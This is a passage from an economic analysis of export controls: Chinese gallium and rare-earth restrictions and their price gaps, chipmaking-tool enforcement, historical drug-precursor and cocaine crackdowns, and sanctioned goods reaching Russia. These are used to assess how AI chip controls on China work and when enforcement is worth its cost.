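With minerals, China is the one restricting exports, and manufacturers in America, Japan and Europe pay the higher price. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* cites US Geological Survey estimates that China made 99 percent of the world's primary (newly refined) gallium in 2025, so buyers have few other sources when Chinese officials withhold an export licence.

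China has added controls in stages since 2023 and suspended some of them after a trade truce with Washington in late 2025:

| In force from | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | in force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports to American military users | in force |
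| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium | in force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The licence requirements matter more than the suspended bans. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing remains, although the White House described the truce as the "de facto removal" of China's controls. Hart and Funaiole found in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that Chinese gallium exports to the United States had not meaningfully resumed by the spring of 2026. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers for chips, had received most of the permits it needed for customers in Asia and Europe but none for customers in America.

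### Two prices for one metal

The price reporting agency Fastmarkets tracked gallium in Rotterdam from before the first controls. The June 2026 range comes from the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Γάλλιο* (2026), and Hart and Funaiole give the April figure, a record at the time:

| Date | What had just happened | Price per kilogram outside China |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | nothing yet | $250 to $265 |
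| Early July 2023 | Beijing announced licensing from August | $265 to $301 |
| 6 December 2024 | Beijing banned sales to the United States | $470 to $550 |
| April 2026 | the ban had been on hold for five months | $1,850 |
| June 2026 | the same | $2,250 to $2,925 |

China's December 2024 ban on exports to the United States hardly moved the price at first, although buyers had trouble finding offers, according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium germanium export controls*. One European trader thought the ban only formalized what Beijing was already doing. A ban on exports to one country also doesn't necessarily raise prices elsewhere, because traders can sell the metal to other buyers or send it through a third country. The price rose steeply later, as China's exports to all countries fell. Hart and Funaiole report that these exports were 94 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024.

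Growing demand alone would have raised the price of gallium both in China and abroad. Traders would ordinarily narrow any gap between the two prices by shipping gallium from Shanghai to Rotterdam. The column *A gallium lens on China's minerals dominance and how to break it* explains that China's commerce ministry now blocks that trade, so more metal stayed in China and the price there fell while the price abroad doubled.

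A lasting gap between the two prices is therefore the clearest sign that a control binds, meaning that exporters would ship more without it. This gap is better evidence than the China premium on servers because gallium of a given purity is the same everywhere, agencies publish prices on both sides of the border, and the two prices were close before the controls.

In November 2026, 聯合新聞網's *出口限制效應！大陸稀土境外價格狂飆 價差上看百倍* reported Bloomberg's comparison of Chinese and foreign rare earth prices. The table combines that comparison with 2025 figures from Asia Financial's *Yttrium is Latest Rare Earth Concern as Global Supplies Fall* and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Ex-China rare earths premium to grow, especially for heavies*. The last row comes from Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026).

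| Material | On a Chinese licensing list | Foreign price as a multiple of the Chinese price, 2025 | The same, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | yes | 39 | 125 |
| Dysprosium | yes | 4.4 | 20 |
| Terbium | yes | – | 8 |
| Gallium | yes | – | 12 |
| Neodymium-praseodymium | no | – | 0.98 |

The most useful comparison is with neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths that go into the same magnets as dysprosium and terbium but are not among the seven that Fastmarkets (2025) lists as controlled since April 2025. In September 2026 their combined oxide cost about 2 percent less outside China than inside. American and Australian firms produce them, which helps to explain why foreign buyers had enough. Still, if a general rush for magnets had caused the price gaps, neodymium and praseodymium should have cost more outside China too.

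The gap is an imperfect measure too, because an American rule probably caused part of its increase for dysprosium during 2026. From January 2027 the Pentagon may not buy magnets that contain Chinese material, and American buyers were paying more for dysprosium and terbium ahead of that deadline. Buyers who refuse Chinese metal will pay extra for other metal even if China exports freely.

The shutdown of aluminium smelters in the Gulf can explain little of the rise in gallium prices, though Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double as Middle East conflict compounds China's existing gallium* offers it as a rival explanation. Refiners recover gallium before smelting, and nearly all gallium comes from China, where Hart and Funaiole found that prices held steady.

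Germanium is a less clear case. Its price inside China rose almost 102 percent between January and mid-October 2026, to 27,250 yuan (about $4,070) a kilogram, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Germanium prices have risen nearly 102% this year, minor metals sector active*. That is more than the metal cost in Rotterdam at the end of 2024. Shanghai Metals Market's *Supply-demand pattern unchanged, germanium prices continue to consolidate on a strong note* attributes the rise to scarce ore and orders for infrared lenses, so some of the increase abroad would have happened without controls. But it also describes Chinese smelters raising their quotes towards foreign levels, so the controls may have pushed up the domestic price too.

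### How much metal buyers lost

Kern (2026), in *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide were at about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average, and that the European price had risen from around $6 a kilogram at the start of 2025 to $1,150. If China were the only source and demand had not changed, this would imply a price elasticity of demand of about −0.2. Such inelastic demand is plausible because a jet engine needs only a thin coating of yttrium but cannot do without it.

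The estimate is rough because nobody knows how much yttrium is in warehouses. Buyers who draw on stocks use more metal than appears in customs data, and buyers who hoard add to demand. An analyst at the price agency Argus told Bloomberg that someone in this market will suddenly remember having 100 tonnes and offer it at $1 million a tonne.

Chinese exports of gallium fell far more than those of yttrium, but the price of gallium only tripled between early 2025 and April 2026. At a demand elasticity of −0.2, the price would triple if supply fell by about a fifth, not by 94 percent. Demand for gallium may be more elastic than that, but more likely buyers found much of the metal elsewhere.

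American trade data support this. Total US imports of unwrought gallium rose significantly in 2025, while China's share fell below 5 percent, from about 38 percent in 2022. Most of the rest came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which refine no primary gallium but recycle factory scrap. Hart and Funaiole therefore think recycling is the more likely source, though some of the gallium may be Chinese and have passed through those countries.

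An older discrepancy points more directly to rerouting. Chinese customs recorded almost no gallium exports to the United States after 2023, but American customs kept recording gallium from China until March 2025. Shipments of Chinese metal through a third country would explain the gap, although the two agencies also count differently. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) relays a Reuters report that shortages had forced some American companies to redirect shipments through third countries.

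In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries. Customs data cannot rule out a large trade of this kind, because mislabelled gallium appears in them as something else. The price gap is a better check, because it could hardly have reached twelvefold if smugglers were bringing out anything close to the amounts China used to export.

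Yttrium traders have been more cautious. One told Asia Financial that supplies were unlikely to reach America from other countries because companies feared that Beijing would then restrict their own shipments. A government that issues licences can deter rerouting without prosecuting anyone if traders expect to need another licence.

### Why new supply is slow

Forecasts of gallium production outside China are modest, even though a price ten times its old level should attract new producers. According to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, S&P Global expects refiners outside China to be able to produce 20 tonnes a year by the end of 2026, about 678 tonnes less than their customers want. Capacity could reach 386 tonnes by 2030, but buyers outside China would still depend on China for 65 percent of their supply.

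Beijing could lift the controls at any time, and it has now extended its suspensions by only two months. Investors therefore risk building a gallium refinery that is profitable at $2,500 a kilogram but worthless at the Chinese price. After the rare-earth boom of 2009–12, China expanded supply until foreign producers could not compete, as the analyst John Kaiser told Investing News Network. The scarcity rent on gallium can therefore last much longer than it takes to build a refinery, unless governments guarantee producers a minimum price.

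Some buyers have found substitutes. One optics company told Reuters it had halved its germanium use in 18 months by switching materials in some products. Others say the alternatives require redesigning the lens, and some customers buy germanium before finishing the design.

### China's campaign against smuggling

A wide price gap also makes smuggling more profitable. Yttrium oxide cost about $9 a kilogram in China in November 2026. A smuggler who lost nine kilograms out of every ten would have spent only $90 on oxide for each kilogram that sold for $1,150 in Europe. Confiscation is therefore a trivial penalty for smuggling yttrium, though a heavy one for smuggling servers. Only the fear of prison, or a shortage of people who can get the oxide past customs, could keep the gap so wide.

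In December 2025 a Shenzhen court gave a 12-year prison sentence to the leader of a group that had smuggled 166 tonnes of antimony, according to Mondaq's *China Escalates Strategic Mineral Export Controls To "All-of Society Oversight*. That is less than 40 minutes in prison for each kilogram, so the risk of prison again favours large consignments.

Beijing had already run a special campaign against mineral smuggling. TRT World's *China to tighten control on mineral smuggling over security fears* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that false declarations and shipments through third countries were taking "increasingly covert forms". Economists would expect smugglers to respond to a crackdown this way. But the ministry gave no figures, and it was arguing for more enforcement.

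In June 2026 the ministry went further by promising rewards for informers who give their names. The scheme covers unauthorised exports, evasion through third countries and services to illegal exporters, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). The announcement followed the arrest of two Japanese nationals over alleged smuggling, according to Xu's *China's new front in rare earth export violations* (2026).

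If the scheme had closed an important smuggling route, prices outside China should have risen soon after it took effect on 1 July. The European price of dysprosium did rise, from 6.8 times the Chinese price at the end of June to 16.3 times at the end of September, but the Pentagon's deadline explains this at least as well as a crackdown does. Yttrium had already reached nearly $1,100 by May, according to The Oregon Group's *Rare Earth prices surge as China keeps export restrictions*, and cost only slightly more in November. Gallium cost roughly the same in September as in June. Smugglers were probably moving too little metal by then for their arrest to affect prices, because officials already controlled most of the supply through licences.

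### Why a chipmaking machine is harder to hide

A smuggled chipmaking machine is harder to transport and put to use than a kilogram of smuggled gallium, whose buyer needs nothing more from the seller after delivery. The largest machines weigh more than 100 tonnes and travel in dozens of containers. Engineers have to assemble the machine in a clean room and calibrate it, and it then needs spare parts and software that often come only from the maker.

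The maker also sells to a small number of factories and knows where it installed each machine. If one disappears from a factory in Singapore, somebody is likely to notice when the next service is due. A smuggled server can work for years without a visit from Nvidia, but an advanced chipmaking tool without replacement parts or service engineers soon produces faulty chips or none. These obstacles are smaller for older machines, which dealers trade second-hand and independent firms can repair, and for spare parts, which are small enough to carry.

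A restricted factory therefore gains most if the maker or one of its subsidiaries supplies the machine. That happened in the Applied Materials case. The company had been selling the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, so further sales needed a licence.

Applied Materials shipped chipmaking machines to China without an export license in 2021 and 2022, according to BIS (2026). Its American side sent partly built equipment and components to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested the machines before they went on to China. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 shipments, worth about $126 million. Hoodline's *Santa Clara chip titan hit with 252 million China export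 penalty* (2026) reports that the company argued the work in South Korea had substantially transformed the goods, but BIS held that they remained subject to American rules.

In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which is twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum. It must also audit its export compliance, and the managers responsible for the shipments no longer work there. This was hardly an underground trade, since the dispute was over what the law covered and BIS's announcement mentions no front companies, brokers or false labels.

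A penalty of this size can deter a manufacturer even if the chance of being caught is modest. If the company earns a 30 percent profit on each sale and the penalty is twice the sale price, illegal sales lose money on average once the chance of a penalty exceeds 15 percent. Unlike a shell company, Applied Materials also has assets that officials can reach and other sales that depend on their approval. But the penalty came about four years after the last shipment, and SMIC had received the machines. Such tools seem to have no published black-market price, so enforcement's effect on price is unknown.

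### Buying before the rules take effect

Factories that can't easily buy chipmaking tools in secret have good reason to buy them before controls take effect. The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on these tools in spring 2023, but the controls took effect only that summer or later. By ASML's own figures, China's share of its machine sales rose from under a tenth in the first quarter of that year to almost half in the third. ASML said it was mainly filling older orders, so not all of the increase was stockpiling.

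Stockpiled machines weaken a control for longer than stockpiled chips do. A server provides a fixed amount of computing power and falls behind newer models within a few years, while a chipmaking machine can turn out new chips for a decade or more if the factory can keep it running. Chinese chipmakers therefore also have reason to stockpile spare parts.

Governments can limit stockpiling by imposing export controls without notice. Beijing gave gallium buyers about a month's warning in 2023, but its rare-earth controls of April 2025 took effect on the day it announced them. By that November, industry sources quoted by Asia Financial estimated yttrium stocks outside China at between one and twelve months of consumption.

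### What makes an input easy to smuggle

Differences among the three trades affect how far supply can go underground. The figure for servers is based on an assumed weight of about 140 kilograms for a B300 server and assumed prices of $3 million in China and $550,000 in the United States.

| | Yttrium or gallium | B300 server | Ion implanter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | any amount, down to a parcel | one pallet | a truckload or more |
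| Price gap per kilogram | about $1,140 for yttrium | about $17,500 | unknown |
| Makers | refiners, mostly in China | one chip designer, several server makers | a few companies |
| Need for the maker's service | none | moderate | constant |
| Ease of tracing | very hard once melted or mixed | serial numbers, if somebody checks them | maker knows each site |
| Known method of evasion | false labels, third countries | front companies, brokers | the maker's own subsidiary |

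The price gap per kilogram matters less when goods can travel as ordinary freight than when transport is expensive or a courier has to carry them. The antimony smugglers moved 166 tonnes, and a year's gallium shortfall outside China would fit, by weight, into about 30 shipping containers. Customs officers can't test every load of metal, and an ingot has no serial number tracing it to a refinery.

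When only a few companies make a product, officials have fewer to watch, but one insider can divert a great deal, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro. Dependence on the maker's service is a more reliable obstacle because the owner of a smuggled chipmaking machine would have to obtain parts and expertise for as long as it runs, whereas smugglers have to get a server across the border only once.

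Yttrium has by far the widest gap in percentage terms, even though by these measures it should be the easiest of the three to smuggle. This is probably because of where the goods start out. A chip smuggler can buy servers from lawful customers in dozens of countries, and reselling the servers once they are in China is generally not a crime. Nearly all newly refined gallium and yttrium starts out in China, where the government that wrote the controls can imprison the sellers.

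## What crackdowns on drug ingredients and on chips for Russia did

Smuggled B300 servers have been getting more expensive in China for only about a year, too short to show whether a crackdown can keep prices high. The methamphetamine and cocaine markets have longer records, as does Russia's trade in the goods that Western governments have tried to keep from it since 2022.

### Two suppliers closed in 1995

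Most recipes for methamphetamine need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Producing either takes a complex industrial process (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*). Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Methamphetamine producers, like chip smugglers, depend on a lawful product that they cannot make themselves.

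In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. A law from the same period let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market before and after the shutdown:

| | Change | Recovery |
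|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | complete within four months |
| Purity | from 90 to 20 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | down 50 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | down 35 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | down 50 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |

The price recovered much sooner than purity, which suggests that it was measured per gram of powder, regardless of purity. If so, the shortage lasted well beyond four months. A buyer who paid the old price for powder that was 20 percent pure paid 4.5 times as much for the drug in it as when purity was 90 percent. Sellers can't dilute B300 servers, so a shortage has to show up in prices, waiting times or fraud.

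Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. If total consumption fell as much while the price tripled, the price elasticity of demand was about −0.7, or closer to zero if the powder also got weaker. Demand was therefore probably inelastic, so users as a group would have spent more during the shortage. The estimate is rough because drug tests show whether someone used methamphetamine but not how much.

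The shutdown probably caused the fall in use, because it was sudden and affected only one drug, which allows a comparison with other drugs. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies led by James Cunningham on rules for drug ingredients. In California, methamphetamine arrests fell by 51 percent after the 1995 measures, while arrests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change. The reasons for the recovery are less certain. Dobkin and colleagues caution that a single national event is weak evidence of how long such effects last, because other things in the market may have changed later.

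### The sources that each rule left open

Producers recovered partly by turning to products that the rules did not cover. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder but not as tablets. The next law covered ephedrine tablets. A third, in 1996, tightened the rules for sales above 24 grams but exempted blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues report that producers switched to an unregulated source each time, and that many ended up using ordinary cold medicine. American chip rules left similar gaps, which Nvidia lawfully used to sell the A800, the H800 and later the H20.

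Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these cold medicines. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that already had a restriction with those that did not, while allowing for each state's own trend. The restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent and production capacity within a state by about a quarter. But the price, which averaged $49 a gram, did not consistently rise. Estimates of the change ranged from an increase of $2.89 to a decrease of $1.83. Drug tests at workplaces and hospitals showed no fall in use.

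The likely explanation is that Mexican producers replaced the lost output. The DEA estimated that American laboratories with a capacity below ten pounds supplied only 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. A crackdown can thus shut down the producers of a third of a market's supply without buyers noticing, if a larger source can expand. For the same reason, the number of small chip smugglers convicted is a poor measure of chip supply.

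Closing a large supplier had a much larger effect. In March 2007 Mexican authorities took legal action against the head of Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. According to Giommoni, admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell 48 percent in Texas and 56 percent in Mexico, and the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell 35 percent. Mexico banned almost all use of the ingredients in 2008, but this reduced Mexican treatment admissions by only another 15 percent and had no measurable effect in the United States.

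Cunningham's team found that the effects of the Mexican measures lasted up to eight years, compared with one to three years for the American law that took effect in 1989. The eight-year figure is somewhat uncertain because the studies disagree about when the first Mexican restriction began, and so many rules followed one another that their effects are hard to separate. Giommoni also points to an odd result from Canada, where two rules in 2003 apparently raised the purity of American methamphetamine and a third in 2004 lowered it. He finds the evidence convincing for the American rules of the 1990s, but not yet for Canada, Mexico, cocaine or heroin.

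Some evidence suggests that controls on drug ingredients favour larger criminal groups. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated, organised crime became more involved after the government regulated the ingredients, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*. Non-fatal poisonings there did not clearly fall. Some researchers suggest that larger groups also displaced small ones in Canada, but other research found that the number of sellers, importers and exporters there was growing.

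### Cocaine seizures in Colombia

From 2006, Colombia put less effort into destroying coca plants and more into seizing cocaine and closing the laboratories that make it. Colombia's cocaine supply then fell from 522 to 200 tonnes, according to a summary of *Scarcity without Leviathan* that the Cato Institute published. In the United States, the price per pure gram rose as follows:

| Size of purchase | 2006 | 2009 | Increase |
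|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 grams | $40 | $68 | $28, or 70 percent |
| 2 grams or less | $135 | $185 | $50, or 37 percent |

These figures are another test of how dealers pass on a higher cost. If dealers added a fixed sum, the retail price would have risen by $28, and if they added a percentage, it would have risen by about $95. It rose by $50, so a chip reseller's markup may also be partly fixed and partly proportional.

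The price rose surprisingly little for such a large fall in supply. Even with a demand elasticity of −1, a 62 percent fall in supply would multiply the price by 2.6. The United States probably lost much less than 62 percent of its cocaine, because traffickers could draw on stocks, buy from Peru and Bolivia, or send less to other countries.

*Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2020) used monthly changes in cocaine seizures in Colombia to study violence in Mexico, through which much of the cocaine passed. When seizures made cocaine scarcer, violence in Mexico increased, especially near the American border and where several cartels operated. According to the paper's abstract, the fall in Colombian supply could account for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009.

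An earlier version by Castillo, Mejia and Restrepo (2014), also titled *Scarcity without Leviathan*, explains how shortages can lead to violence. If demand is inelastic, a shortage raises the trade's total revenue. Traffickers then have more reason to steal that revenue from each other and to defend it by force, because no court protects it. The monthly data are good evidence that seizures led to violence, but the annual totals fit this explanation poorly. If American supply had fallen as much as Colombia's, spending at the wholesale price would have dropped by about a third. No similar violence is known in the chip trade, though broken contracts and vanished deposits suggest that high prices make cheating more tempting there too.

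Seizures may not have caused the whole price increase. Cunningham's team attributes the increase to a US rule of December 2006 on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to process cocaine. Giommoni doubts that the rule could have worked so quickly, since coca takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street. As with B300 prices in 2026, several possible causes coincided, making their effects hard to separate.

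Coca growing can also move. In the second half of the 1990s, it declined steeply in Peru and Bolivia but expanded in Colombia, which made up for most of the loss. New growers need only suitable land and a few seasons, so cocaine supply can recover in a way that chip smugglers cannot replicate.

### When buyers switch to something worse

Methamphetamine producers who couldn't get ephedrine could instead start from a different chemical, phenyl-2-propanone. The resulting drug is half the potent form of methamphetamine and half a much weaker one, and separating them takes an extra step. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, the potent form made up a smaller share of the samples that American authorities tested. Mexican producers later mastered the extra step, so the method no longer meant a weaker drug. Chinese developers who switch to Huawei's chips are also betting that an inferior substitute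 will improve, though the controls on chipmaking tools make that bet riskier.

A control on one drug can defeat its purpose if users switch to another. In August 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and therefore hard to snort or inject. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths then rose faster in American states where OxyContin misuse had been common than in states where it had been rare. The new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin, but some users switched to heroin, which is more dangerous.

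OxyContin users could switch to heroin quickly because it already had dealers and plenty of supply, whereas Huawei's chips are scarce. A switch to heroin also makes a drug policy less successful, but American officials partly want a switch to weaker chips, at least as long as it doesn't help Chinese chipmakers catch up.

### Controlled goods for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports of chips, machine parts and many other goods that Russia's arms industry needs. Russia's trade in these goods resembles chip smuggling into China more than drug dealing does, because the goods are legal elsewhere and Russian buyers often get them through intermediaries. But most of these goods are much cheaper and easier to replace than an AI server.

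The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT found that Chinese exporters' prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, while their prices for similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). Prices to Russia therefore rose about 72 percent relative to prices elsewhere. Using a somewhat different method, BOFIT found that Turkish exporters' prices for sanctioned goods rose 25 to 55 percent more than their prices for other goods, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

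These figures cover much more than chips, including goods such as ball bearings. By 2024 Russia was spending 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but getting 13 percent fewer, so the price had roughly doubled. The dollar value of this trade alone would give the false impression that Russia was importing far more.

The same problem may explain why studies seem to disagree about how much of its lost imports Russia has replaced. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost exports for two-thirds of strategic products. If the paper measured exports in dollars, some of that replacement is higher prices rather than more goods. The latest edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, finds that import volumes of the components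 that matter most to Russia's arms industry fell steeply after the controls began. China now accounts for about 75 percent of reported exports of these goods to Russia, and direct exports from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared.

Trademarks in customs records can also show whether a Western company's product still reaches Russia after the company stops selling there. *Decision to leave*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, finds that the share of Western brands in Russian imports fell from about 50 to 35 percent. For industrial and dual-use goods, brands from neutral countries replaced 23 to 39 percent of the lost trade, and intermediaries in neutral countries who sold Western brands replaced another 20 percent, for a total of 43 to 59 percent. New routes appeared within months, and many firms began importing for the first time.

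Prices of the Western brands that still reached Russian buyers rose by up to 35 percentage points more than those of similar goods from neutral brands. Chupilkin and colleagues also found that intermediaries handled more of the trade and charged higher markups when the manufacturer had taken a stricter public position against serving Russia. This supports the idea that a manufacturer's own efforts can make diversion more expensive, as Nvidia's halt to shipments in Southeast Asia may do. But a manufacturer's public position may also reflect the kind of product it sells, so the higher markups may have other causes.

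Some goods took a simple route to Russia. An earlier study by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose 30 percent more than exports of other goods to those countries. The increase replaced only a small part of what the EU had sold directly to Russia, though a large part for some products. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the unexplained exports to the three countries disappeared on the way. The paperwork named a buyer in Kazakhstan, for example, but the goods had to cross Russia to get there and never arrived.

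Seizures can hardly explain Russia's higher prices. If sellers faced no other costs, the break-even formula implies that the authorities would have to stop about 42 percent of shipments to produce a 72 percent premium. More likely, Chinese exporters charge more to make up for payment problems and the risk of Western sanctions, and because they know that Russian customers have few alternatives. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that switching to more expensive supplier countries doesn't explain the rise in Russia's import prices, which fits with sellers charging Russian customers more than before.

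### How long prices stayed high

The cases differ in how many producers there were and how quickly other supply arrived. The table includes the B300 for comparison.

| Case | Producers or suppliers | New supply | Main substitute | Price rise | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | two suppliers with over half the market | within months | unregulated medicines | threefold | four months; purity took up to 18 |
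| Cold-medicine limits, 2004–06 | many small laboratories | quickly, from outside the state | Mexican methamphetamine | none found | – |
| Colombian cocaine, 2006–09 | many growers and traffickers | incomplete | cocaine from other countries | 37 to 70 percent | still high in 2009 |
| OxyContin, 2010 | one manufacturer | no return of the old pill | heroin | not studied here | lasting change |
| Chinese goods for Russia | many | within months | neutral brands | about 72 percent more than elsewhere | at least until 2024 |
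| B300 servers in China | one chip designer | unclear | older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips | over fivefold in quotes | still high in December 2026 |

Prices can stay high even when new suppliers arrive quickly. Russia found new routes within months, but its buyers were still paying a large premium two years later. The sanctions remained in force and kept adding to sellers' costs, whereas the 1995 shutdown was a single shock that producers could recover from. The earlier drug shortages fall between these cases, with high prices lasting about 18 months for American cocaine in 1989–90 and more than two years for Australian heroin.

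AI chips most resemble the methamphetamine ingredients, because a few companies make both by processes that smugglers cannot copy. But that did not keep methamphetamine expensive, because illegal producers could divert ephedrine from other lawful products instead of making it. Chip smugglers likewise need to divert only part of the lawful supply. Epoch AI's median estimate was that they brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, while Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock that December.

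Diverting new chips is harder than buying cold medicine because servers are expensive and the seller may ask where the buyer will install them. Smugglers can't make chips, so how soon the price falls depends on how quickly they find new insiders and plausible front companies.

The 1995 shutdown was also a larger shock. It cut off more than half the supply of methamphetamine ingredients at once, while Supermicro's channel carried perhaps 11 to 21 percent of the chips smuggled through 2025. If losing that channel had been the only cause of the price rise in early 2026, and other smugglers had replaced it as quickly as methamphetamine producers found new ingredients, B300 prices should have started to fall by late summer. Instead they almost doubled between June and September. Either smugglers were much slower to replace the lost supply or, more likely, growing demand and further restrictions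 also raised prices.

Servers also keep working for years, whereas a drug is used up when taken. When methamphetamine ran short in 1995, use fell almost at once. If no smuggled servers reached China for four months, its data centres would still have their existing chips and would only grow more slowly. A short interruption would therefore affect China's total computing power much less than the 1995 shortage affected methamphetamine use, even if the price of new servers tripled.

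Ageing also complicates the comparison. A B300 will lose value once better chips are available, whatever happens to enforcement, so a fall in its price in 2027 or 2028 would not by itself mean that smugglers had found new routes. The China premium is a better guide because the same server ages in both countries. If the scarcity rent disappeared and chips became more like the goods that Russia buys, the premium could settle well below its late-2026 level but stay above one for years.

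## What the economics implies for the design of controls

If the aim of chip controls is to keep computing power out of China, they work by raising prices there, which makes buyers settle for fewer servers. A price of $3 million for a B300 server therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls have failed. They should be judged by how much computing power they keep out and what that costs.

One drawback of controls is that smugglers profit from them. If they can deliver a server for about $1.54 million, the break-even price at a 35 percent chance of loss, and sell it for $3 million, every 1,000 servers bring them almost $1.5 billion in scarcity rent. Smuggling also conceals who has the chips, which a licensed sale would record, and a smuggled server may run in a data centre that no American official knows about.

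American companies also lose lawful sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because many other customers were waiting. They could both be right if Jefferies counted only the lost Chinese demand. Lost sales cost chip companies little while chips are scarce, but they cost more once production catches up with demand.

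### When a ban is worth its cost

Becker and colleagues asked when a government should punish suppliers. Even if catching them costs the government nothing, a crackdown raises suppliers' total costs and buyers' spending when demand is inelastic. Society then has less of the good and bears higher costs, so the crackdown makes sense only if the good does more harm than it is worth.

Let V be the marginal social value, which is what one more unit is worth to its buyer minus the harm it does to everyone else. With P as the price before any enforcement and e as the price elasticity of demand, enforcement is worthwhile only if:

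V / P < 1 + 1/e

If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, restricting a good makes sense only if its harm to others is more than twice what the buyer would pay. At −1.5, restriction can make sense even if the good has some net value to society, as long as that value is less than one-third of what the buyer would pay.

In the earlier illustration of 1,000 smuggled servers, raising the chance of capture from 20 to 50 percent cut deliveries by 267 servers and increased buyers' spending by $333 million. The tighter enforcement is justified only if each server kept out would otherwise have done about $1.25 million of net harm.

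The test is stricter when supply is slow to expand, because enforcement then deters fewer buyers. If supply and demand both have an elasticity of 0.5 in magnitude, the harm must exceed four times the price.

These results assume a government that cares about everyone in the market. That is reasonable for drugs, since most users and many dealers live in the country that bans them. But Washington may ignore the losses of Chinese firms that pay more for servers. About $118 million of the extra $333 million would go to hardware makers outside China. An American official who wanted a rival to waste money could count the rest as a gain.

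On this narrower view, enforcement is worthwhile if the harm a server would do to the United States exceeds what American taxpayers and companies lose by keeping it out. Elasticity then matters only because it determines how many servers a given price rise keeps out. The $450 million the administration requested for BIS would come to about $129,000 per server if it prevented a tenth of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Because BIS also spends its budget on much other work, this figure overstates the cost per server unless enforcement prevents much less than a tenth of that smuggling.

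American politicians count a rival's gain as a loss. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said in December 2026 that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No one seems to have published a dollar estimate of the harm from chips reaching China, and the harm surely depends on how the chips are used. Eight chips used to answer a bank's customers' questions do less harm than the same eight in a cluster that trains a frontier model. Anyone who gives Chinese users' interests the same weight as American ones has to apply the stricter test of Becker and colleagues.

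### A tax instead of a ban

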